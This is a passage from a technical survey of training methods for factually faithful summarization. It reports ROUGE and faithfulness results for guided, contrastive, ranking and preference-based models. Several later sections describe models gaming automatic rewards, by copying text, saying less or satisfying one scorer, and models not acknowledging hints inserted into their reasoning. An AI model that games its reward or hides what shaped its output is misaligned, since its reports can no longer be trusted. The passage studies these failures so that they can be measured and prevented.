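| BART | 44.21 | 21.23 | 41.17 |
| Salience task as supervision only | 44.57 | 21.55 | 41.49 |
| Predicted salience given to the decoder | 46.27 | 22.64 | 43.08 |
| Gold salience given to the decoder | 54.85 | 31.36 | 52.14 |

Supervision alone adds 0.36 points of ROUGE-1, and giving the predictions to the decoder adds another 1.70. Most of the gain therefore depends on the same connection that lets a wrong prediction reach the summary. Varying the loss weight from 0.5 to 1.5 changed ROUGE-1 by only 0.02 on development data.

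### What gold labels reveal about the reference

Replacing SEASON's predictions with gold labels adds 8.58 points. This shows that the decoder uses the labels, and Wang and colleagues conclude that better salience estimates would help. But gold labels, like the oracle questions, depend on the reference summary, so they give the decoder information about which sentences the human writer drew on.

Ghoshal, Einolghozati and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization by Controlling Confounding Effect of Irrelevant Sentences*, derive a formula that also measures this leak. Let D be the document, S the reference summary and Z the gold labels. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Knowing the gold labels lowers the best achievable summary loss by

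$$H(Z\mid D)-H(Z\mid D,S)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the labels after reading the document, and the second is the uncertainty after reading both the document and the reference. In SEASON the second term is zero, because the two texts determine the labels. The first is at most 1.44 bits per sentence if the labels are split 15%, 35% and 50%, or about 43 bits for an article of 30 sentences. The real figure is lower because a news article's opening sentences are predictably important.

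The formula gives zero for predicted labels because they are calculated from the article alone and so contain nothing about the reference that the article doesn't. The 1.70 points must therefore come from making the article's information easier to use. The 8.58 points reflect both mistakes that a better classifier could avoid and choices by the human writer that no classifier could work out from the article, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

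A large ROUGE gain from gold labels also doesn't mean that the summaries became more faithful. *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński et al., 2020) trained BART to summarize an article together with a list of keywords. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 was 45.65 with keywords predicted by a tagger and 64.65 with keywords chosen using the reference summary. Human raters gave both sets of summaries 4.6 out of 5 for factual consistency, the same score as plain BART. The raters were crowd workers who gave most summaries more than 4, so they may have missed small differences.

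### Training on gold labels and testing on predictions

SEASON's decoder receives gold labels during training but predicted ones afterwards. This mismatch resembles exposure bias, with labels instead of words. Because every label the decoder receives in training is correct, training gives it no signal for when to disregard one.

Training on predicted labels as well, the obvious remedy, lowered the score in the *GSum* comparison mentioned earlier. GSum has a second encoder for the guidance, and its decoder attends to the guidance before the document. The table gives ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail for a BERT-based version with selected sentences as guidance. The same kind of model without guidance scores 41.58.

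| Guidance in training | Predicted guidance at test time | Gold guidance at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 43.78 | 55.18 |
| Predicted | 41.61 | 43.07 |

The model trained on gold guidance gains 11.4 points when it gets gold guidance at test time, while the model trained on predicted guidance gains only 1.5. Training on unreliable guidance apparently taught the second model to ignore it, so its score with predicted guidance is almost the same as with none. Ignoring the guidance would protect the model from errors in it, but would also make the guidance pointless. *PromptSum* (Ravaut, Chen and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that PEGASUS did better when trained on gold lists of names than on predicted ones.

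CTRLsum partly addresses keyword prediction errors by randomly dropping keywords during training, so the model learns to include important information even when no keyword refers to it. This prepares the model for missing keywords but not for wrong ones.

A guided model does worse than an unguided one if the predictions guiding it are poor enough. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (Trienes, Youssef and colleagues, 2023) applied GSum to chest X-ray reports, where the summary is the radiologist's short conclusion. GSum scored 46.3 on ROUGE-1 with one predicted sentence as guidance, compared with 48.4 for an unguided model and 58.8 for GSum with gold guidance. One sentence was too short for 46% of the reports, and letting the number of sentences vary raised the score to 49.9.

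The variable-length version beat the unguided model on ROUGE, but it also added more content that the radiologist had left out. Senior medical students compared summaries of 100 reports with the radiologists' conclusions:

| Measure | Unguided | Guided, variable length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that omit a finding | 52% | 43% |
| Summaries that add a finding | 44% | 57% |
| Added passages of any kind | 67 | 92 |
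| Share of additions that contradict the report | 23.4% | 29.3% |

An added finding may still be correct, because the report may contain it even if the radiologist's conclusion doesn't. The last row comes from an automatic entailment check against the report itself. If its shares apply to all the added passages, about 16 passages contradicted the report without guidance and about 27 with it. Guidance made the summaries more complete but probably also introduced more errors.

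### Hard, soft and coarse predictions

SEASON can pass on a prediction in two ways. The hard version uses the vector for the most probable degree and discards the other probabilities. The soft version averages the three vectors by probability:

$$\zeta_j=\sum_{l=1}^{3}P(z_j=l\mid D)\,e_l$$

where e_l is the vector for degree l and z_j is the salience of sentence j. Suppose the classifier gives the sentence about the cracks a 0.45 chance of being in the top group, 0.40 for the middle and 0.15 for the bottom. The hard version treats it exactly like a sentence that is certain to be in the top group, and a slight shift in the probabilities would move it to the middle group. The soft version passes the doubt on to the decoder.

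A setting called τ makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. At τ = 1 they stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the model in effect squares them and rescales them to sum to one, which changes the example's probabilities to 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06.

| Use of the prediction | ROUGE-1, development data |
|---|---|
| Hard | 46.48 |
| Soft, τ = 0.1 | 46.76 |
| Soft, τ = 0.2 | 46.94 |
| Soft, τ = 0.5 | 46.98 |
| Soft, τ = 1 | 46.59 |

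The soft version, which gives the decoder a mixture of vectors, did better at every setting, even though the decoder had trained only on vectors for a single degree. Salience has a natural order, so a mixture of neighbouring degrees may be easy to interpret. Names have no such order, and a list of names also cannot express a soft prediction, because each name is either included or left out.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the classifier less confident through label smoothing. They moved a fifth of each label's probability to the neighbouring degrees, so that the classifier is penalized less for mistaking a top sentence for a middle one than for a bottom one. This made little difference, raising ROUGE-1 from 46.38 to 46.48 and lowering ROUGE-2 from 22.83 to 22.81.

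The number of degrees mattered more. Two degrees gave a ROUGE-1 of 45.94, three gave 46.38 and four gave 46.37. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which finer labels give the decoder more information but the classifier gets them wrong more often. The results are consistent with that explanation, although the difference between three and four degrees is too small to support it. Wang and colleagues measured only ROUGE in these comparisons, so it is unknown whether softer or coarser predictions lead to fewer false statements.

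### Faithfulness ratings for guided summaries

To evaluate the finished model, Wang and colleagues had three crowd workers per article answer yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Positive votes for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.21 | 76.77% |
| SEASON | 46.27 | 78.11% |
| GSum | 45.94 | 79.46% |
| Human reference | – | 75.76% |

The percentages fit 228 votes out of 297 for BART, 232 for SEASON and 236 for GSum. SEASON's four-vote lead over BART could easily be due to chance. The question is also a problem, because it asks whether the summary gives "any additional information not covered by the news". Read literally, a "yes" means the summary is unfaithful, but Wang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better. Some crowd workers may have been confused too.

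The evidence in *GSum* is stronger. Three people rated the faithfulness of summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 3, for the BERT-based model with four types of guidance:

| Guidance | ROUGE-1 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.58 | 2.12 |
| Selected sentences | 43.78 | 2.39 |
| Keywords | 42.21 | 2.35 |
| Subject-relation-object triples | 41.40 | 2.30 |
| Summaries of similar articles | 40.88 | 2.31 |

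All four types of guidance improved faithfulness by a statistically significant amount, including the two that lowered ROUGE. Surprisingly, summaries of *other* articles helped about as much as facts from the article itself. Some of the improvement may come from the extra encoder and attention layers rather than from the content of the guidance. A version trained with random guidance would test this.

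### Selecting sentences and hiding the rest

SEASON and GSum let the decoder read the whole document, so it can recover from poor guidance. SURE-Summ, a model by Ghoshal and colleagues, summarizes the answers to a question on an online forum. It first extracts the relevant sentences from each answer, then writes a summary from only the question and those sentences, so the decoder can't recover from a poor extraction by reading the full answers. One network does both tasks and trains on the sum of their losses, with sentences that people marked as relevant serving as the gold labels for extraction.

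The rest of the text is hidden because irrelevant sentences can cause intrinsic errors. For a question about how to keep mice out of a house, plain BART generated advice to block holes or cover them with plastic. It had combined advice to keep food in plastic containers with advice to seal cracks with silicone.

SURE-Summ matches BART's ROUGE-1 of 30.2 and scores 20% better on an automatic measure of faithfulness, the probability that a separate BART model assigns to the summary. This scorer is given only the sentences that SURE-Summ selected when it scores SURE-Summ, but all the answers when it scores plain BART. That puts plain BART at a disadvantage, because the scorer was trained on short sets of relevant sentences. The measure also can't penalize a summary for following a misleading selection.

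Human judges compared three versions with plain BART:

| Version | More faithful | Less faithful | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE-Summ selects and writes | 53.2% | 27.7% | 19.1% |
| SURE-Summ selects, a separate BART writes | 52.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% |
| RoBERTa selects, a separate BART writes | 41.0% | 59.0% | 0% |

RoBERTa is a pre-trained language model that Ghoshal and colleagues trained only to select sentences. In the two versions with a separate BART, the same kind of model writes the summary, but a different one selects the sentences. RoBERTa's selections overlapped slightly less with the gold sentences (53.9 on ROUGE-1, against 57.6), and the final summaries had almost the same ROUGE-1 (30.6 and 30.8). Judges found the summaries based on RoBERTa's selections less faithful than plain BART's in 59% of cases, compared with 26.3% for the other selector. The automatic measure did not reflect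 this problem at all, and both versions scored far above plain BART on it.

This is good evidence that wrong selections can cause unfaithful summaries, but the percentages are consistent with samples of only 38 to 47 examples. Oddly, the RoBERTa version also had no ties, while about a fifth of the other comparisons did, so the ratings may not be fully comparable.

### Changing the prediction while keeping the document fixed

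A cleaner test uses one trained model and one article, and changes only the prediction:

1. Generate a summary with the model's own prediction.
2. Generate more summaries with a correct prediction, a random one and a plausible false one, all in the same format.
3. Split each summary into separate claims and have people check them against the article.
4. Count the unsupported claims that appear or disappear with each replacement.

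For the bridge article, the false prediction might be a plan that reads "Who found the cracks? Tidewell". If the summary names Tidewell as the inspector, the decoder has followed the plan instead of the article. The correct prediction should come from the article, because a gold label based on the reference could include "Norfolk". If the decoder never receives the prediction, replacing it doesn't affect the summary, so the test has to compare models trained on correct labels with models trained on deliberately wrong ones.

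One example in *GSum* comes close to this test. The article is about Nathan Dailo, a father from Sydney who gets his baby to sleep by stroking his face with tissue paper. The model wrote an accurate summary when its guidance was a retrieved summary about a man who pulled out his son's tooth with a golf ball. When the guidance was a retrieved summary about a photographer from Dorset, the model's summary opened by saying that a "mother-of-two from sydney" had won an award for photographing children. The guidance caused the false claim, since nothing else had changed.

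He et al. ran a larger test with CTRLsum, but used only names that occur in the article. They took 100 articles and requested a summary about each name in them. The name appeared in 94.8% of the summaries, compared with 29.0% for plain BART, which received no request. For another 100 articles, they requested one summary about an important name, taken from the reference, and one about an unimportant name, which appeared in neither the reference nor the article's first three sentences. Judges found 99% of the summaries about important names correct, and all of those about unimportant names. Predicting an unimportant name may therefore do little harm to faithfulness if the name occurs in the article, at least on CNN/DailyMail, where the model can stay close to the source.

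*Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* describes a replacement in the other direction, from flawed plans to good ones. The researchers trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, to write a plan of events and then a summary of a short story. They then replaced its plans with ones that Claude had written from the human summaries. Two of the researchers checked the claims in summaries of five stories:

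| Version | Plan points in the summary | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | – | 75.33% |
| Plans as a separate training task | 71.92% | 74.15% |
| Model's own plan first | 91.68% | 74.09% |
| Claude's plan first | 87.77% | 84.57% |

Giving the model better plans cut the share of unsupported claims by about 40%, from 25.9% to 15.4%, although AlignScore, an automatic entailment measure, fell slightly, from 52.4 to 50.0. The researchers saw the model follow a good plan and then add invented content. Wrong plans therefore appear to cause some of the errors, while many others arise after a correct plan has set the topic. This split is rough because there were only five stories, and because supplying a plan also stopped the model from writing overlong plans that left little room for the summary.

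When plans were a separate task, the decoder never received a plan while writing the summary, yet 72% of the points in the model's plans appeared in its summaries. The same model produced both from the same story, so it picked out many of the same events. The wrong labels and wrong sentences in the loan summaries could agree for the same reason, without the labels having caused the errors.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes a method that uses keywords from the article to steer word choice. Of 500 XSum summaries, 232 had errors, and the researchers attributed 120 of those to keywords that didn't capture the article's topic. This attribution also calls for caution, because they did not report replacing the keywords to see whether the errors went away.

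In the examples examined in *What Is That Talk About?* (2025), a model that planned its summaries of scientific talks as lists of questions made fewer unsupported claims than other models. But deleting a question from the plan removed its answer from the summary only to some extent, so the decoder doesn't always follow the plan.

### Wrong topics and hints in large language models

A user's request can act like a false topic label. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked language models for a summary of what a set of documents said about a topic none of them covered. GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote one about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did 44% of the time. Both models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat, and any claim about the missing topic must be unsupported.

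More recent experiments insert wrong hints into questions or into a model's written reasoning. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that correct hints raised accuracy, while elaborate wrong hints lowered it. Simple correct hints helped even though the rate at which models mentioned them was often below 10%. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted an instruction into a model's reasoning to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. These insertions influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it. Changing a summarizer's plan and checking whether the summary changes is therefore a better test of whether it relied on the plan than asking it.

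These experiments also show which controls a test on summaries would need. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including a supposed expert's opinion and a leaked answer key, to suggest the same wrong answer to a question, so a difference in the hints' effects can't come from the answer itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds a single sentence to an agent's reasoning before it chooses a move. Even a neutral sentence that named no move changed the agent's preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A summary might likewise change after any edit to its plan, so a fair test would compare the effect of a false plan with that of a harmless rewording of the original plan.

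Some plans never appear in writing. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, sometimes represented a later part of its answer internally before writing it. In some coding tasks, it planned towards a wrong answer or chose the wrong plan from several competing ones. To replace such a plan, an experimenter would have to change the model's internal vectors rather than edit text. The same is true of whatever a summarizer has learned to predict from a supervision-only task.

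## Losses computed on whole summaries

A summarizer can also learn by comparing complete summaries. This requires some way to tell which of two summaries is more faithful, but no labels for names, questions or facts. The ordinary loss gives the model no examples of summaries to avoid. The methods in this section add them, either by corrupting the reference summary or by automatically scoring the model's own output. These methods can mislabel a faithful summary as false.

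### Making false summaries on purpose

Cao and Wang (2021) began *CLIFF* by having two annotators mark errors in 600 summaries from BART and PEGASUS. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's had at least one extrinsic error, even though the annotators did not count unsupported details that Wikipedia confirmed. The models often gave lower probabilities to invented details. In one summary, BART assigned a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a correct first name that the article didn't supply.

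They then produced false summaries in four ways. One reference describes an owl found emaciated in Flintshire.

1. Swap a name for another of the same type from the article. Flintshire becomes Bettisfield, an intrinsic error.
2. Mask a name, or a name and the words related to it, and let BART fill the gap without reading the article. The owl is now found in South Yorkshire, an extrinsic error.
3. Cut the reference off before a name and let a fine-tuned summarizer, which has read the article, finish it. This version has Nottinghamshire.
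4. Take the summarizer's own summaries in which a name or number began with a low-probability token. One has an injured golden owl in Lancashire.

The true summaries are the reference and a version translated into German and back. For two true summaries i and j, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{CL}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

Here h is the average of the decoder's final vectors for a summary, passed through a small network, and sim is the cosine between two such vectors. The sum runs over all the other summaries of the article, true and false, and τ is 1. With two true summaries and four false ones, the loss is 1.61 if all the vectors are identical. It falls to 0.90 if the two true summaries have identical vectors and the false ones have vectors at right angles to them. Cao and Wang add this loss to L_sum with a λ of 1.

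The contrastive loss separates vectors inside the decoder, in the hope that this will change which words the model chooses. It doesn't directly penalize the probability of a false summary. Unlikelihood training does, but it lowers the probability of every token in the false summary, including the correct ones, which make up nearly all of the sentence that has Tidewell finding the cracks. When both methods were trained with false summaries made by swapping names, unlikelihood training cut BART's FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail from 49.1 to 32.4, while the contrastive loss raised it to 51.0.

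Both methods treat the reference as true, even when the article doesn't support it. The gap-filling method keeps a false summary only if it contains a name that appears in neither the article nor the reference. For the bridge article, the model could therefore learn that "Norfolk" is right and "Suffolk" is wrong, although the article supports neither.

### What the false summaries contribute

Cao and Wang included a control in which the "false" summaries are summaries of other articles in the same batch, with no constructed errors.

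| Model and dataset | Training | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | Ordinary | 33.09 | 23.92 | 37.14 |
| | Contrast with other articles | 33.18 | 24.88 | 36.76 |
| | Contrast with low-confidence output | 33.35 | 25.47 | 36.19 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | Ordinary | 32.50 | 25.48 | 39.07 |
| | Contrast with other articles | 32.64 | 24.96 | 38.42 |
| | Contrast with low-confidence output | 33.21 | 25.18 | 38.18 |
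| BART, CNN/DailyMail | Ordinary | 50.94 | 49.07 | 40.82 |
| | Contrast with other articles | 50.99 | 52.18 | 40.98 |
| | Contrast with low-confidence output | 51.05 | 50.05 | 41.01 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | Ordinary | 50.21 | 44.44 | 40.39 |
| | Contrast with other articles | 51.03 | 51.81 | 39.38 |
| | Contrast with low-confidence output | 50.85 | 53.73 | 39.30 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the control gained about as much as the models trained with real errors. Human judges also found similar gains in factual consistency. They preferred the control's summaries in 20.7% of comparisons with ordinary BART and ordinary BART's in 2.3%. For the model trained with low-confidence output, the figures were 20.0% and 2.3%. The gains on this dataset therefore didn't come from a better ability to recognize wrong names. On XSum, real errors helped more than the control did. Judges preferred the model trained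 with low-confidence output in 31.3% of comparisons and ordinary BART in 7.0%, compared with 21.7% and 10.3% for the control.

There is little evidence that real errors make better training material than artificial ones, though they should, because a swapped county may look nothing like the mistakes a model makes by itself. On XSum, low-confidence output had the best QuestEval score with PEGASUS, but with BART it only tied with masking names and related words, and all the kinds of constructed error scored between 33.15 and 33.35. No human judges compared contrastive training on the two kinds of error. Using the model's own output also carries a risk that swapping avoids, since a low-probability name may be correct, in which case the model learns to avoid a faithful summary.

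### Ranking summaries by question answering

Instead of constructing errors, a program can score the summaries a model already writes. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, a question-answering measure that takes its questions from the summary. Scoring a training set this way would take 584 days on one graphics processor, according to Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*. (Nan also led the earlier work on marking names.)

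Their substitute, QUALS, is 55 times faster because a single model writes each question together with its answer. With ℓ for the model's average log-probability per token, the score over M question-answer pairs is

$$\mathrm{QUALS}(D,S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\ell(q_i,a_i\mid D)-\ell(q_i,a_i\mid S)\big]$$

In a summary of an AirAsia crash, BART gave the flight number as 4U 9525, which belonged to a Germanwings flight in the training data. The question about the flight number scored −2.615, so its tokens were on average about 14 times less likely given the article than given the summary. The question about the airline, which BART named correctly, scored −0.054.

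The training method, CONSEQ, starts from a fine-tuned BART. It takes the references with the highest QUALS scores as good examples. For bad ones, it samples six summaries per article, keeps the worst, and selects the lowest-scoring of those. Only articles with both a good and a bad example remain. The loss raises the probability of the good summary and lowers that of the bad one:

$$L=-\log p(S^+\mid D)-\log\big(1-p(S^-\mid D)\big)$$

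As written, the second term would have almost no effect, because the probability of any whole summary is tiny. It did have an effect in the experiments, so the code presumably applies it token by token.

| Dataset | Training | QAGS | FactCC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Ordinary | 29.77 | 23.64 | 45.18 |
| | Good examples only | 31.92 | 22.68 | 45.02 |
| | Good and bad examples | 34.36 | 22.42 | 44.67 |
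| CNN/DailyMail | Ordinary | 82.84 | 68.33 | 44.24 |
| | Good examples only | 83.84 | 69.40 | 44.62 |
| | Good and bad examples | 84.75 | 72.83 | 44.40 |

About half of the QAGS gain comes from further training on high-scoring references, which is a form of data cleaning. QAGS is also similar to the score used to select the examples. Annotators found CONSEQ's summary more consistent than ordinary BART's for 18 of 100 XSum articles and less consistent for 9. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The CNN/DailyMail split of 18 to 7 is more convincing.

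FactCC scores fell slightly on XSum. Nan and colleagues discount this because FactCC accepts only 21% of XSum's references. That isn't a strong argument, because 21% is about right given that Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of those references. A better reason is that FactCC's scores are almost unrelated to errors in XSum summaries. A good measure would have a strongly negative correlation with the share of erroneous tokens, but on Cao and Wang's annotated summaries FactCC's correlation was −0.02, compared with −0.43 for QuestEval.

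Ranking also avoids training on rewards, which can be unstable. REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, multiplies the gradient for a sampled summary by its score. When Nan and colleagues tried it, BART's summaries became unintelligible after a few hundred updates. Proximal policy optimization is more stable because it limits how far each update can move the model. Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues used it on BART and PEGASUS in *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (2021). Judges found BART more consistent with reward training on 15 of 30 XSum articles, and more consistent without it on one. For PEGASUS, the counts were 14 and 5.

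Those are large margins, but the reward compares answers from the summary with answers from the *reference*. If the reference puts Westmere Bridge in Norfolk, a summary that omits the county can get a lower reward. The judges also saw the reference, which may have made an unsupported detail seem supported.

### Choosing examples on which two measures agree

BRIO, the ranking method from the first section, uses ROUGE to decide which candidate is better. Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, keep its loss and change the ranking. With f(S) for the log-probability of a summary, adjusted for length, and the candidates numbered from best to worst, the loss is

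$$L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\;f(S_j)-f(S_i)+(j-i)\,\delta\big)$$

A pair adds nothing once the better summary leads by the margin δ for each place between them.

Ranking candidates by FactCC alone can make the two losses conflict. For example, if a faithful candidate is worded differently from the reference and a false one differs from it by a single name, the ranking loss favours the faithful candidate, while L_sum raises the probability of most of the words in the false one. EFactSum removes such pairs. It uses FactCC to sort six candidates into faithful and unfaithful, then keeps the faithful ones with the highest ROUGE scores and the unfaithful ones with the lowest, so that FactCC and ROUGE rank the remaining candidates in the same order.

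DAE in the table is a second factuality measure, based on grammatical links between words. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Model | FactCC | DAE | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | PEGASUS | 24.33 | 0.426 | 47.07 |
| | BRIO | 21.47 | 0.452 | 48.69 |
| | CLIFF | 24.54 | 0.386 | 46.33 |
| | EFactSum | 30.48 | 0.417 | 47.24 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 49.07 | 0.049 | 43.04 |
| | BRIO | 30.35 | 0.093 | 47.53 |
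| | CLIFF | 51.84 | 0.047 | 44.14 |
| | EFactSum | 60.74 | 0.041 | 44.37 |

BRIO, whose ranking ignores the source, has the best ROUGE on both datasets and the worst factuality scores. EFactSum's agreement rule worked as intended. Without ROUGE in the selection, EFactSum's FactCC on XSum was nearly as high (29.83), but its ROUGE-L dropped from 39.45 to 38.34, below plain PEGASUS.

Dixit and colleagues take the improvement in DAE as a sign that the model did not exploit quirks of FactCC. That is reasonable on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, however, FactCC rose by a quarter while DAE improved by 2%, which looks more like a model learning to satisfy one scorer. They did no human evaluation. One example they present as a success comes from an article on Lesbos, where arrivals had fallen from more than 5,000 a day to four. PEGASUS wrote that arrivals had halved in the past week. EFactSum changed the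 period to the time since the EU's deal with Turkey but still wrongly said that arrivals had halved.

### When the scorer's mistakes become training targets

A small experiment on newspaper editorials is an unusually clear example of a flawed scorer. In *MULTIOPED*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained BART to state an editorial's position in one sentence. Two "teacher" classifiers scored each generated sentence, one for relevance (92% accurate) and one for whether it was for or against the proposal (75% accurate). BART's auxiliary task was to predict the teachers' outputs.

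The stance teacher scored the model trained on both tasks highest, with 74.3% of sentences on the right side, compared with 72.3% for plain BART. Human raters scored it lowest, at 69.0% against 70.5% for plain BART. They gave the highest score, 79.5%, to the model trained on stance alone, which the teacher had scored at 73.4%. With 100 editorials the smaller gaps mean little, but the teacher's ranking clearly did not predict the human one. Another weakness is that BART predicts the teacher's verdict from the question and the text it is summarizing, so the auxiliary loss is low even when BART writes a sentence on the wrong side, as long as it correctly predicts that the teacher will mark the sentence wrong.

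Ye and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels while keeping the training pairs the same. They had BART write two nearly identical summaries of each XSum article, one using beam search, which tracks several partial summaries at once, and one by always choosing the most likely next token. An earlier method assumes that the beam-search summary is more faithful, which is true on average but often false for individual pairs. Training on this assumption lowered BART's AlignScore from 61.9 to 36.3. Labeling the pairs with two factuality measures instead, and dropping pairs where the measures conflicted, raised the score to 86.1.

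The training method is direct preference optimization. For a preferred summary y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[f(y_w)-f(y_l)]\big)$$

In the standard version, f is the change in a summary's log-probability since this stage of training began, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. One of the two measures compares sentence vectors with the source, and the other is an entailment model. They don't need to share a scale, because each is used only to choose one summary from a pair. They disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the summarizer and dataset.

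These are the AlignScores when both summaries in each pair came from beam search:

| Labels | BART, XSum | Llama-3.2-3B, XSum | BART, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Sentence vectors only | 71.4 | 85.0 | 94.0 |
| Entailment only | 79.7 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Both, all pairs | 78.5 | 87.5 | 94.7 |
| Both, disagreements removed | 86.6 | 88.7 | 94.1 |

For BART on XSum, adding a second measure didn't help until the filter removed the pairs on which the two measures disagreed. Across all the models and pair types, filtering helped in 11 of 16 settings, including seven of the eight on XSum but only four of the eight on Reddit posts. Filtering works well against mistakes that the measures don't share, but if both rate the same false summary as faithful, the pair stays in. AlignScore is also an entailment measure, so it may miss some of the same errors as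 one of the measures used to label the pairs.

The gains were far smaller for newer models: 2.6 points for Llama and 0.7 for a distilled DeepSeek model on XSum. In a comparison of overall quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the trained DeepSeek model's XSum summaries over the originals only 39% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that the preferred summaries had more detail and that their own models had learned to leave details out.

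### Copying and saying less

A model can raise a faithfulness score without getting better at stating facts in its own words. In tests for *GenerationPrograms* (2025), extractive summaries had the highest faithfulness scores and abstractive ones the highest ROUGE-L. Entailment rewards carry the same risk. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) warn in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* that more consistent summaries may be less informative or more extractive.

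Dixit and colleagues measured copying with a score that rises as a summary shares less wording with its source. EFactSum raised this score from 57.9 to 60.7 for BART and from 25.2 to 31.2 for PEGASUS, so copying doesn't explain its gains. CLIFF lowered BART's score to 52.2. When they adjusted for copying, CLIFF's FactCC score was 39.8, below plain BART's 42.1, which suggests that some of CLIFF's improvement on CNN/DailyMail came from extra copying.

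The clearest measurements come from a neighbouring task, answering questions from retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write the usual reward, the share of supported sentences, as

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

where ρ is the share of sentences copied, and s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model wrote itself. In one human-labelled collection these rates were 98.1% and 87.8%. At those rates, going from 40% to 70% copied raises the reward from 91.9% to 95.0%, and not one of the model's own sentences has become more reliable.

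They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, which samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried the usual defences and preference optimization.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Refusals | Correct answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for leaving the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
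| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| Preference pairs with equal copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Every version scored higher but gave fewer correct answers. In the last row, copying increased even though the two texts in each pair contained about the same amount of copying. Near-identical pairs, as in Ye and colleagues' method, therefore do not fully prevent this increase.

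Pham and colleagues respond by assigning credit to each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and it adds information beyond the question. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for the same question. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Summaries have no question to check against, so a summarizer would need another test for sentences that add no information.

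In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) raised scores on many automatic measures by appending phrases without content. For most measures, adding a random sentence from the source to a false summary raised the score at least as much as correcting the error. QuestEval was an exception, but it barely responded to corrections either, which is a reason not to read much into CLIFF's gains of a few tenths of a point. GPT-4o-mini, asked directly for a rating, was the hardest to fool, but its own knowledge could skew its ratings. When the researchers altered the source to contradict well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2%. It might well accept "Norfolk" if the bridge really is there, even if the source doesn't support it.

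### Choosing among finished summaries

A scorer can also pick the best of several finished summaries without changing the model's weights, so each mistake affects only one summary. Cao and Wang tried this with FactCC on BART's XSum candidates. The FactCC score rose from 23.9 to 38.5 while QuestEval slipped from 33.1 to 33.0, and they concluded that the method picked odd wording without improving factuality. But their own judges found the selected summaries more consistent than BART's usual ones in 23.7% of comparisons and less consistent in 4.7%. The judges also rated them less informative more often (12.3%) than more informative (3.3%).

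Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, add a second signal. Their program samples 16 candidates and 64 further summaries from the same model, and combines two scores for each candidate:

$$\text{score}=w\,Z(\text{consensus})+(1-w)\,Z(\text{consistency})$$

Consensus is how well the candidate agrees with the 64 other summaries according to an entailment-based measure. Consistency is how well it agrees with the article, and Z puts the two on a common scale. The value of w is 0.75. An invented detail that appears in one sample rarely appears in the rest, so consensus should expose it, but it would miss a detail that the model has learned to add every time, such as a county.

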